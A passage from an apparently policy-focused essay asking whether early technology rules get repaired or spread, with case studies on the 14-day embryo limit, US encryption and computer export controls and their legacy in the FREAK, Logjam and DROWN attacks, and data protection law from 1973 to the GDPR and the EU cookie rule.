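The rule on human embryos began from unease about science moving too fast, but unlike the others it is a moral limit, not a forecast of an accident. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that no human embryo be kept alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's axis, appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Parliament wrote the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Canada, Australia, Sweden and several other countries also put it in law, and others, including China, put it in guidelines.

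For a long time the 14-day limit did not hold back research, because scientists could not keep embryos alive for much more than a week. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew them for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed research beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work. It set no new limit but asked for review of each project and for public discussion. Its guidelines cannot override national law.

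Where a statute sets the limit, only legislators can change it. In 2023 the Dutch health council advised extending the limit to 28 days, and Britain's fertility regulator recommended the same in November 2024.

The British 14-day limit on embryo research should not be counted as a flawed rule awaiting repair. Parliament reviewed the 1990 Act thoroughly in 2008 and changed a good deal of it, but kept the limit. Many people accepted embryo research because the limit existed, so it worked partly by staying fixed. New laboratory skills mean that the limit now prevents more research, but they don't show that the committee made an error.

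### How long repair took

The table starts the clock when the body responsible for a rule, or experts it had commissioned, acknowledged that the rule needed changing.

| Rule | Flaw acknowledged | Repair | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines | Late 1976 | Revision in January 1979; exemption for K-12 in July 1981 | 2 years; about 4½ years for K-12 |
| US plant-pest rule | January 2004 | New rule in May 2020, struck down in December 2024 | 16 years, then undone; nearly 23 years so far |
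| EU approval procedure of 1990 | February 1998 | New directive in March 2001, replacing the old one in October 2002 | 3 years to adopt; under 5 to replace |
| EU definition, for edited plants | April 2021 | Regulation in June 2026, applying from July 2028 | 5 years to adopt; 7 to apply |
| 14-day limit | Parliament has acknowledged none | Kept in 2008 | Not counted |

The starting dates are debatable. Counting from the 2018 ruling would add almost three years to the EU's time for edited plants, and a government can make its record look better by commissioning the study late. The table can rule out some explanations, but it has too few cases to rank the rest precisely.

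**Who could change the rule** explains part of the pattern. NIH could rewrite its own guidelines and did so quickly once it had a procedure. The stem cell society took five years after the 2016 experiments to change its rule, and legislators who wanted to follow it had to pass a law. But APHIS could also rewrite its own rule without asking Congress, and it has taken far longer than the EU took to pass legislation through two chambers. The power to amend a rule helps only if the agency can settle on a text and defend it in court.

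**Public opinion** fits the European standstill well, since the same directive produced 18 approvals before governments turned against the technology and none for the next five and a half years. It explains the American failure less well. The 2008 proposal failed after drawing a great many comments, but the 2017 proposal drew hardly any and also failed. Opinion also worked against some restrictions, as when American scientists organised to stop the bills in Congress.

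**Trade interests** pushed for looser rules in Europe but against them in the United States. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* reports that American industry groups, an interested party, estimated their losses from the European standstill at about $300 million a year. The Commission resumed approvals while the WTO case was running. Yet American grain handlers criticised the looser US rule of 2020 because they feared it would disrupt exports to countries with stricter laws. Stricter rules abroad can thus make a domestic rule harder to relax.

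The wording of the early rules determined whether officials could repair them or a new law was needed. The EU listed techniques, so first a court and then the legislature had to deal with new ones. Canada regulates plants with novel traits, however breeders produced them, so its agencies could explain in guidance in 2022 and 2023 how the existing rules applied to gene editing, and Parliament did not have to act. The American plant-pest test was worded broadly enough to look neutral, but it depended on one method of modifying plants.

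### What would show that the early date caused the delay

Critics of early law need to show that the EU would have been quicker to change its rules if it had legislated in 2015, with the same hostile voters, instead of in 1990. Britain offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. When it left the EU's legal system at the end of 2020, it kept the EU's GMO law unchanged. Parliament passed the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act in March 2023 to free certain edited organisms in England from that law, and the system for plants opened in November 2025. The governments of Scotland and Wales opposed the change and kept the old definition. Since all three started from the same early rule, its date cannot explain why England changed it and the others did not, though it could still explain why England took nearly five years.

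If rules become harder to change with age, as the critics argue, resistance should come from people who now rely on them and not only from those who disliked the technology from the start. In Europe, organic farmers and sellers of food labelled as GMO-free rely on the legal definition of a GMO, and *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists organic production among the reform's remaining limitations. But many organic farmers opposed genetic modification before they had any market to protect, so their resistance alone cannot show whether it comes from reliance on the rule or dislike of the technology. It would be much stronger evidence if sellers or testing companies with no objection to the technology had lobbied to keep the old definition.

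The other missing comparison is a country that legislated late and had a hostile public. Nigeria passed its first biosafety law in 2015 and had guidelines for gene editing by 2020, but its government favoured GM crops. If a country wrote its first law after CRISPR, faced opposition as strong as Austria's or Denmark's, and still corrected its mistakes within two or three years, that would support the claim that starting early slowed the EU's corrections. If that country also took a decade, the opposition would more likely be the cause.

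## Are flawed early rules repaired? Export controls on cryptography and computers

American officials capped the strength of most exported encryption in 1992 and dropped the cap in January 2000, whereas the Agriculture Department is still trying to replace its 1987 plant-pest test. By 2000, however, programmers had built the weak encryption into the software that protects web traffic. Researchers who scanned the internet in March 2015 found that 36.7% of the secure web servers that browsers trust would still use the weak encryption.

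### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades after the Second World War, nearly all the buyers were governments, and the United States put every kind of encryption on its munitions list, the register of military goods. Diffie and Landau (2005) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that each export needed its own State Department licence, which named the product and the customer and could take months to arrive. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised the department. When licensing civilian goods with some military use, the Commerce Department considered whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. The munitions law had no such provision, so officials could stop a sale even if the customer could easily buy the same thing from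 a Swiss supplier.

Officials put encryption on the munitions list to stop foreign states from buying American equipment and using it to hide their messages from American intelligence. This suited the late 1940s, when encryption came in machines, few companies made them, and the United States accounted for just over half of the world's economy. Diffie, who helped to invent public-key cryptography, and Landau consider that the controls achieved their aim for forty years out of fifty. Unlike the scientists at Asilomar, who guessed at a danger that turned out smaller than they feared, these officials judged their own time correctly, and the facts changed later.

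Export controls on cryptography changed because computers began to exchange data. Two people on the telephone can recognise each other's voices, but two computers need cryptography to communicate securely, so banks and shops came to want the protection that the military had. Officials tried to separate civilian systems from military ones by strength, "much as guns might be classified by caliber", as Diffie and Landau put it. The comparison fails because a system good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message.

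### What a 40-bit limit allowed

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department struck a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software. Products that used either of two approved methods would get quick export approval if their secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. The munitions listing was already old, but the 40-bit limit was an early rule because officials set it while the technology was changing fast and hardly anybody had used the web.

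A bit is a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An attacker with no better method tries every key in turn. The table assumes a machine that tests a billion keys a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | About 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 65,536 times as many | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | 256 times as many again | About 585 years |
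| 128 bits | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years |

Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 needed about a month to break a 40-bit key, which works out at some 420,000 keys a second. A month of secrecy is little use for product plans or personnel files. Yet the NSA had reasons to dislike even 40-bit encryption. Its equipment had a fraction of a second to pick out the messages worth recording, and could not have done so if a large share of the world's traffic had been encrypted, even weakly.

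The limit also grew weaker each year without anybody changing it, since every doubling of computer speed cancels one bit of key.

Public-key encryption needs much longer keys than secret-key encryption for the same strength. In RSA, the best-known public-key system, the public key contains a very large number made by multiplying two primes, and an attacker can work out the primes instead of trying every key. The export limit for RSA was 512 bits, according to Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015). Diffie and Landau treat a public key of about 650 bits as equal in strength to a 64-bit secret key, so a 512-bit RSA key was weaker than either.

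### Eight years of concessions

The government first tried to replace its limit with a system it preferred. In 1993 it proposed Clipper, which had 80-bit keys and a built-in way for federal agencies to read messages. Hardly anyone adopted it.

Three years later the National Research Council, which Congress had asked for advice, published a study by sixteen experts, many of them former officials. They concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm, and that companies should be able to export 56-bit products easily. The Clinton administration loosened the controls in stages. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in December 1996. The move changed less than it seemed to. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* explains that the department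 still did not have to consider whether foreign buyers could get the same product elsewhere. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years, but only if they promised to develop "key recovery", which lets a third party, and through it the police, unlock a message.

The administration dropped that condition in September 1998, but by then customers wanted 128-bit keys. In December it persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate their export controls, to decontrol mass-market products only up to 64 bits. Nine months later it announced that key length would no longer have much effect on export controls.

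The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put this into effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could now sell encryption of any strength, usually after a technical review, to individuals and firms everywhere except in seven countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism. Programmers who gave their source code away had only to tell the bureau where they had posted it. Sales of non-retail products to foreign governments still needed a licence. Officials thus kept their original concern, that foreign states would hide their messages, but stopped applying it to everybody else.

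The repair took three and a half years counting from the experts' report, the equivalent starting point to the one used for the gene technology rules, and less than eight counting from the 40-bit deal. It also lasted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption but found no support in Congress or the White House and gave up within weeks.

### Why officials gave way

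The rule depended on an identifiable maker shipping a finished product. In the early 1990s Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, showed that this fit software poorly when he wrote Pretty Good Privacy, an email program with keys far longer than the limit allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for over a year and then dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's code as a book, in type that a scanner could read easily, and the government did not object. Companies also found ways around the rule. Green reports that RSA Security hired foreign developers because importing strong encryption into the United States was easier than exporting it.

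Foreign companies were also selling strong encryption. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, 149 more than eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used methods stronger than the 56-bit American standard. Brokat, a German company, entered internet banking by offering banks stronger encryption than Netscape's or Microsoft's exported browsers had, and took half the European market.

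An industry group, Americans for Computer Privacy, helped to pay for that survey, and a count of products does not measure their sales. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found that American software still dominated world markets. But it also found that customers could not judge encryption for themselves and sometimes chose a foreign product because of the greater claims on its label. Foreign supply persisted. Schneier (2016), in *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey*, found that 412 of the 619 organisations selling encryption were outside the United States.

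American companies had a direct interest in ending the limit, since a typical computer maker earned more than half its revenue abroad. Making a strong version for home and a weak one for export was expensive, and the two had to work together, so many companies sold the weak version everywhere. Bradford's argument about single versions applies here in reverse, because a rule about exports lowered the security of products at home, where no law limited encryption. Diffie and Landau, who both worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems, argue that officials came to value the controls at least as much for this domestic effect as for the foreign one. If they are right, the limit served a purpose that its makers had never put to Congress, and whether it was flawed depends on the purpose it is judged by.

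The companies found allies in Congress. By 1999 a bill to free most encryption exports had more than 250 sponsors in the House, a majority. Five committees had approved versions of it, although two versions were much stricter than the original. The administration announced its new policy as the bill headed for a vote of the full House. Diffie and Landau read this as a way of conceding the substance of the bill while keeping the power to regulate, which a statute would have taken away. They also mention that Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president, needed Silicon Valley's support.

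#### Code as speech

A lawsuit also threatened the controls. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a new encryption method online as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. He argued that having to ask for a licence first violated his freedom of speech. A federal district court agreed, as did an appeals court in May 1999, by two judges to one. The appeals court objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security, with no firm deadlines and no review by a judge.

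Other judges saw code as closer to a machine. The State Department allowed the export of a book of encryption code but not of a diskette containing the same code. Philip Karn sued, and the court sided with the department, reasoning that a diskette made it easier for foreign intelligence services to encode their messages.

No court settled the matter. At the end of September 1999, two weeks after the government announced its change of policy, the appeals court withdrew its ruling so that more judges could rehear the case. The January rule came out before the rehearing, and the Commerce Department then told Bernstein that he could post his code. The government had avoided a Supreme Court decision that might have permanently ended its power over source code.

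These pressures all peaked in 1999, so nobody can say how much each contributed, but the contrast with the plant-pest rule is still instructive. The executive branch could change both rules without a vote. But no American business had come to rely on weak encryption as grain exporters relied on strict crop rules. The companies that did gain from the limit, such as Brokat, were foreign and had little influence in Washington. Even the intelligence agencies had lost some of their enthusiasm, because officials had defended the controls in public by talking about terrorists and drug dealers, and their proposals drifted towards what the police wanted. The police wanted access to particular suspects' messages, while the NSA wanted to sift through everybody's.

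### A speed limit for computers

The Commerce Department also limited exports of powerful computers, which are useful for designing weapons. It measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The roughly 50 countries in its second-strictest group, including China, Russia, India and Israel, could buy machines below a set limit without a licence. The limits come from Johnson (2000), *Export Controls*, testimony to a Senate committee for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and from two GAO reports, *Export Controls* (2000) and *Export Controls* (2002).

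| Date | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| Just before February 2000 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| Announced February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every fifteen months. It was one of the most adaptable rules of its time, judged by how easily officials could change the number.

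The administration changed the export limit on computer performance to keep up with the market. In August 2000 it set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because manufacturers expected to sell large numbers of eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS by early the next year. Johnson objected that officials were relying on manufacturers' forecasts instead of actual sales. Officials also had not worked out which foreign uses they feared. Congress had required the president to address every military use of computers below a new limit, and a study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172, but the president's report covered 22 of them. American engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter on machines of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, which military buyers in Russia and China could import without a licence by early 2000.

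Officials could reply that a limit below the speed of ordinary machines stops nobody. The Register (2001) reported that the Clinton administration thought the controls ineffective partly because buyers could always find computers in other countries. GAO accepted that powerful machines were becoming easier to get but noted that most came from American companies and their subsidiaries, which had to obey American rules.

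The more serious flaw was in the unit, MTOPS, which depended mostly on a processor's clock speed and did not reflect how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory. It also applied to single machines, while engineers were learning to join many cheap computers into a cluster. By 1999 they had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anybody could buy, two and a half times the limit the president set the following year. A research centre in India, one of the restricted countries, had a cluster. Running a cluster was harder than building one, because users had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would have done, so clusters were not a complete substitute for a single powerful machine.

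Government specialists and the industry both told GAO that the measure was outdated and invalid. An advisory committee had examined three replacements, but none solved the problem of clusters. GAO asked for a panel of experts to look for something better. The Commerce and Defense departments said they were already studying the question, but supplied no documents when GAO asked for them. In January 2002 the Bush administration raised the limit again, still using the same unit. IT World Canada's *GAO* reports that the administration cited the expected arrival of many 32-processor machines and the ease of building clusters, and that GAO again found the increase inadequately justified.

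Raising the threshold was simple, and this may have made it easier to put off replacing the measure, because each increase headed off complaints from companies. Legislators who let an agency adjust a compute threshold for AI models should expect the same temptation to change the number instead of replacing the measure.

### The weak keys that stayed behind

Netscape, an early browser company, designed the protocol for secure web connections, called SSL and later TLS, while the export limits were in force. A browser connecting to a secure site sends a list of the encryption methods it can use, and the server picks one. American browsers could use strong methods and exported ones could not, so Netscape put weak "export" methods on the list as well. The engineers who wrote the 1999 version of the standard kept them, although the government was already abandoning the limits. Adrian, in *A Retrospective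 on the Use of Export Cryptography*, asks why they did. *FREAK Attack*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), explains that the methods survived after 2000 because some software still depended on them.

For fifteen years most specialists thought this harmless, because modern browsers no longer asked for the weak methods. In 2015 and 2016 researchers published three attacks that proved them wrong. The first, FREAK, worked like this:

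1. A browser asks a server for ordinary RSA encryption.
2. An attacker who controls part of the network between them changes the request to export RSA.
3. The server replies with a weak 512-bit key.
4. The browser never asked for such a key and should reject it, but a bug in widely used software, including Apple's, makes it accept.
5. The attacker works out the two primes behind the key and can then read and alter everything that passes.

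The last step, breaking the weak key, took about seven and a half hours and $104 of rented computing. That was too slow to do during a single visit, but many servers created one weak key at startup and reused it until they restarted. An attacker who broke that key could spy on every vulnerable visitor until then. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the website of the NSA, the agency that the weak keys were meant to help.

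The second attack, Logjam, did the same to Diffie-Hellman, another way of agreeing on a key. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, traced it to a flaw in the protocol, so even browsers without bugs were vulnerable. A browser could not tell a weak exchange from a strong one, so its only defense was to refuse short keys altogether. Breaking the weak form took about a week of preparation for each prime number that servers used, after which each connection could be broken in under a minute. Among the popular sites that still offered the weak form, 82% used the same prime because it came with the same server software.

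The attack in *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) did not need to downgrade the victim's connection. Attackers recorded well-protected modern connections, then sent altered copies of one encrypted message to any server that shared the same key and still accepted the 1995 version of SSL. In that version's export mode, only 40 bits of the session key were secret, so attackers could try all 1.1 trillion possibilities and learn a little more about the original message from each useful reply. Reading about one in a thousand recorded connections took some 40,000 of these probes and under eight hours, and cost $440.

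The scans for the three studies, with figures for FREAK from Censys' *The FREAK Attack*, gave these shares of sites at risk:

| Attack | Top million sites | Servers with certificates that browsers trust | All secure web servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK (March 2015) | 9.6% | 36.7% | 26.3% |
| Logjam (2015) | 8.4% | 3.4% | Not reported |
| DROWN (March 2016) | 25% | 22% | 33% |

These are the shares of servers that an attacker could have used, and the real danger was smaller. FREAK also needed a faulty browser, and all three attacks needed someone able to intercept the traffic. The researchers showed that the attacks were possible, but not how often criminals or spies had used the weak modes. The 1995 protocol also had serious faults unrelated to export law, and DROWN was so widespread partly because operators used one key for several services. Still, the 512-bit and 40-bit keys that the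 attackers broke were there because of the American limits. Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted those limits before engineers drafted the 1996 version of SSL.

The government repaired its rule within eight years, but the weak encryption methods left over from it remained in software for another fifteen or sixteen. They were sometimes very easy to remove. Within a week of FREAK's publication, the share of trusted servers that accepted export RSA fell from 36.7% to 6.5%, and a year later it was 1.8%. Most of the exposed sites ran on a few large delivery networks such as Akamai, which could fix them all at once. In these cases the weak methods had survived mainly because nobody thought they mattered, which is neglect rather than lock-in.

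The older protocol was much harder to remove. In 1996 two cryptographers predicted that its weaknesses would stop mattering once servers no longer accepted it, but twenty years later 17% of secure web servers still did. Despite news coverage of DROWN, the share of all secure servers at risk fell only from 33% to 28% between 1 and 26 March 2016. Thousands of separate operators had to act, and many of them ran mail servers or old equipment that they seldom checked. Each had been following the usual advice to support every method so that no visitor was turned away. The discarded rule kept shaping practice because no single body could change what all these operators did, which is close to lock-in.

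A rule's effects can outlast its repeal if the rule changed what people built. When the Commerce Department raised its computer limit, exporters stopped filing some forms and there was nothing left to undo. The encryption limit, however, had made companies put a weakness into a shared standard, and withdrawing the rule did not remove that weakness from servers abroad. A sunset clause would not have helped, since it would have ended only the legal limit. After the DROWN attack, the maintainers of OpenSSL, the software behind a large share of secure servers, changed it so that operators could no longer set up a server vulnerable to the attack. They could have removed the export methods in 2000, but the US government, which had required those methods, gave nobody the job of making sure they were removed.

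## Do early rules spread? Data protection law from 1973 to the GDPR

Data protection law has spread through both companies and legislatures, whereas the American limit on encryption reached other countries in software, without any foreign government copying it. The GDPR was a late revision, although supporters of early AI laws often cite it as proof that the first to legislate sets the pattern. The EU adopted it in 2016, 46 years after the first data protection law, and applied it from May 2018. By then well over a hundred countries had data protection laws.

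### From Hesse to Brussels

The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law in 1970. It covered only files that state offices processed by machine, and it created an independent commissioner to oversee them. Sweden passed the first national law, the Data Act, in 1973, which also covered companies.

Few organisations then owned a computer, and Swedes worried mainly about large registers such as the census. Legislators wrote the Act to address that worry. Anyone who wanted to keep a computerised register of people needed a licence from a new Data Inspection Board, which set conditions for each register. Sending such data abroad for processing also required permission.

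Licensing every register became impractical once computers were cheap and common. In 1982 the Swedish parliament limited individual licences to the more sensitive registers. An official inquiry proposed a new law in 1993, but Sweden did not replace the Data Act until 1998, when it had to implement an EU directive. The new Personal Data Act dropped the licences and set general principles for anyone handling personal data. Legislators took nine years to ease the Data Act's main flaw and 25 to remove it.

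The new Act also had problems. In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, made a web page about her colleagues which mentioned that one of them had injured her foot. Prosecutors charged her, and in 2003 the EU's Court of Justice held that data protection law covered her page. Sweden responded in 2007 by allowing people to mention someone in ordinary text unless doing so violated that person's privacy. The GDPR, which applies directly in every member state, ended this exception in 2018. A rule that spreads by overriding national law can therefore undo fixes that an early adopter has made.

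The Swedish model itself did not spread far. Norway also introduced licences in 1978, but the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, left them out of its data protection convention of 1981. The convention instead set out the principles that organisations should collect data fairly and for stated purposes, keep it accurate and secure, and let people see and correct it. Britain passed its first data protection law in 1984, partly to join the convention and partly because businesses feared losing work from countries that restricted exports of data.

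The EU's 1995 directive required every member state to have a law built on similar principles and to block transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. The GDPR kept most of the directive's principles and added new duties and fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

### Counting the countries

The best-known count is *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws* (2025), by the Australian law professor Graham Greenleaf. It lists 172 countries with a national law by March 2025. An average of 3.3 countries a year have passed their first such law since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020. The list starts with Sweden rather than Hesse because it covers only national laws, and Hesse is a German state.

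Other counts differ because they use different criteria. Simpson, in *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*, reported that 179 of 240 jurisdictions had a data protection framework, covering about 80% of the world's population. That directory, from an association of privacy professionals, is more recent than Greenleaf's list, but it leaves out state laws and laws for single industries, so California's residents do not count as covered. CEPA maps only the spread of the GDPR.

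These totals count laws without measuring how well they work, so South Africa, Egypt and Indonesia each add as much as Germany does. South Africa passed its law in 2013, but it did not become fully enforceable until mid-2021. Egypt passed one in 2020 and, according to CEPA, had no regulator to apply it. Indonesia's 2022 law provided for a supervisory body that still did not exist in mid-2025.

### How the rules travel

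EU rules on data reach other countries by three main routes:

- **Adequacy decisions:** The European Commission can declare that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Companies can then send data there without special safeguards.
- **Contracts:** A European company that sends data to a country without such a decision usually has to bind the recipient by contract. The Commission publishes standard clauses for this. A payroll firm in India may therefore follow European rules for its European clients whatever Indian law requires.
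- **Copying:** Legislators use the EU's text as a model. According to CEPA, Sri Lanka modelled its 2022 law directly on the GDPR, and Brazilian officials cited the GDPR as a model for theirs.

Adequacy decisions give governments the most direct incentive. South Korea's parliament, for example, amended the country's 2011 law in 2020, partly to put all data protection powers in one commission, and the EU then granted a decision. But the European Commission has granted fewer than twenty, so most of the 172 countries with a data protection law don't have one.

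A country can also obtain an adequacy decision without closely copying EU law. New Zealand has one, although its 2020 law gives people no right to move their data from one company to another. Japan obtained one in 2019 partly by agreeing to supplementary rules for data that arrives from the EU, so Japanese companies could treat European and domestic data differently. This limits the Brussels Effect, which depends on separate treatment being costly.

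An adequacy decision can even slow reform. Argentina has had one since 2003 and still relies on its law of 2000, which, unlike the GDPR, doesn't require organisations to assess risky projects in advance. Canada also kept its decision with a law from 2000. The Commission could withdraw either decision, but it renewed both in 2024.

The EU has had less success spreading its data protection rules to the United States, its largest trading partner. European judges struck down two arrangements for transatlantic data transfers, but Congress has still never passed a general privacy law, leaving California and other states to pass their own.

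### The GDPR or an older trend?

The big acceleration in new data privacy laws began before the EU adopted the GDPR. In *2020 Ends a Decade of 62 New Data Privacy Laws*, Greenleaf and Bertil Cottier counted 142 countries with a law by the end of 2019. Of these, 80 had passed their first law between 1973 and 2009, about 2.2 a year, and 62 in the 2010s, or 6.2 a year. The pace has slipped slightly since 2020, to 5.4 new countries a year. That is still above the long-run average of 3.3, which can give the mistaken impression that the GDPR set off a wave of legislation.

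A defender of the GDPR can answer that fewer countries are now left to legislate. Of the directory's 240 jurisdictions, 160 had no law at the start of 2010, and about 39% of those passed one in the next ten years. Of the 98 that remained in 2020, about 31% passed one in little more than five years, which is a faster rate. The GDPR may be part of the reason, but so may the example of neighbours and regional agreements, such as the one West African states signed in 2010. The Commission published its draft of the GDPR in January 2012, so the draft may also have influenced some laws passed in the mid-2010s.

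The content of the laws is better evidence of influence than their dates. Greenleaf's *The Influence of European Data Privacy Standards Outside Europe* (2012) identifies ten features, including an independent regulator and limits on exporting data, that distinguished European rules from the weaker guidelines the OECD published in 1980. The 33 laws he checked outside Europe had, on average, about seven of the ten, so the OECD guidelines are unlikely to be the common source. The result also shows that European rules were spreading well before the GDPR, and that much of the influence people credit to the GDPR belongs to the 1995 directive and earlier laws.

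The GDPR's influence is easiest to see in countries that already had a data protection law. Greenleaf concluded for the first time in *Global data privacy laws 2025* that revisions of existing laws now matter more than first laws in new countries. Switzerland, Japan and New Zealand all revised or replaced older laws in 2020, and CEPA links each change to the GDPR. But the EU does not always deserve the credit, since Japan's revision dealt with notifying people of data breaches, a duty that California had introduced in 2002, long before the GDPR.

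Some governments drew on a text that the EU was about to replace. Turkey passed its law in the spring of 2016, within weeks of the GDPR's adoption, but based it on the 1995 directive. It amended the law in 2024 to bring it closer to the GDPR, including its rules on sending data abroad. Waiting for the GDPR would have given Turkey a more current model, but its citizens would have had no general data protection law in the meantime.

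### What the GDPR cost

Governments that copy a law may also reproduce its harmful effects. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that launches of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

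The missing launches include potential hits, because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. Suppose that one new app in a thousand becomes a hit. If developers launch 50,000 apps instead of 100,000, users lose about 50 hits. Using a market model based on this idea, Janssen and colleagues estimated that in the long run the GDPR cuts both app use and the benefit users get from apps by about a third.

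The exits and missing launches were observed, but the long-run loss depends on the model. The GDPR's effect is also hard to separate from other causes, because the law applies to any app with European users, so there was no obvious unaffected group for comparison. Around the same time, in August 2018, Google began requiring new apps to support a recent version of Android, which could also have discouraged some developers. The loss estimate also leaves out whatever value people place on better privacy.

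Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded the outside vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for jobs such as advertising and counting visitors, before and after the GDPR took effect. Within a week, the websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share.

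This supports the complaint that complex rules favour large companies, but the effect was mostly short-lived. By the end of 2018 the total number of vendors and their concentration had returned to about their old levels. The change lasted only in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. Websites may have cut back on vendors out of caution and then relaxed when few fines followed. If so, a law's side effects depend heavily on how strictly officials enforce it.

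A comparison of EU and American companies suggests a more durable effect. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider and found that EU companies cut the data they stored by 26% and their processing by 15%, relative to similar American companies. A privacy regulator might count some of this reduction as success, since one aim of the GDPR is to stop companies from keeping data they do not need.

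Garrett Johnson, who also worked on the vendor study, reviewed this research in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (2022). Most of the studies he reviewed, though not all, found harm to companies, including weaker performance, less innovation and less competition. There was less evidence of benefits, partly because privacy is hard to value, but some studies did find measurable improvements. Johnson also stressed that control groups are hard to find. If American companies changed their practices because of the GDPR, comparing them with European ones will understate its effect.

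These harms do not count against early legislation as such. The EU wrote the GDPR after more than four decades of European experience with data protection, and legislators still could not foresee how app developers would respond in 2018.

### The cookie rule

Europe's rule on cookies is a clearer example of an early flaw that lasted. Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, for example to remember a shopping basket or track the visitor across other sites. The EU's e-Privacy Directive of 2002 required websites to tell visitors about cookies and let them refuse. In 2009 legislators amended it to require consent first, except for cookies strictly necessary for a service the user had asked for. Websites responded by adding the banners that visitors across Europe now see.

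The directive's consent rule is technology-neutral. It covers storing or reading any information on a user's device, whatever the method. But when the Commission reviewed the rule in 2017 to replace it, it concluded that the rule covered harmless practices, such as counting visitors, and missed some newer ways of tracking people. It also acknowledged that users faced consent requests they did not understand.

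The Commission proposed a regulation in January 2017 that would have let people set their preference once in the browser. It wanted the new rules to take effect with the GDPR in May 2018, but the member states took until February 2021 to agree on a position, and talks with the European Parliament then stalled. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

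The cookie rule meets the strict test for lock-in, because the Commission had identified the flaw and tried to remove it, but the legislators were deadlocked. By December 2026, almost ten years had passed since that attempt, about twice as long as the EU took to reform its rules for gene-edited plants. A sunset clause would have forced a decision, but it might also have left Europeans with no specific protection against tracking.

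#### The second attempt

The Commission tried again on 19 November 2025, in a companion to the proposal that amended the AI Act. *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (Hitchcock, 2026) describes the GDPR and the e-Privacy Directive as "embedded" measures that the package would reopen. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* summarises the Commission's plan. The member states agreed their own version on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) gives the details on cookies.

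| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | Member states, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the cookie rule sits | Move it into the GDPR | Leave it in the e-Privacy Directive |
| Preference set once in the browser | Websites must respect it | Dropped |
| Wait before asking again after a refusal | Six months | Four months |
| Cookies that need no consent | A longer list | Six purposes, including measuring an audience |
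| Data with names replaced by codes | Not personal data for a company unable to identify the people | Keep the existing definition, add an article on coded data |
| Training AI on personal data | Allowed without consent if the company has a legitimate interest, on conditions | Allowed on the same basis, with a right to object |

The browser setting would have done the most to remove the banners, because users could have refused tracking everywhere with one choice. The member states cut it from their draft on 18 June 2026. In *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* ("Germany and Google want to save cookie banners"), Dachwitz (2026) attributes the cut to intense lobbying. The article appeared on netzpolitik.org, a German site that campaigns for digital rights. In September, 19 groups asked legislators to restore the provision, according to Rijo (2026) in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert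 the cookie banner fix*.

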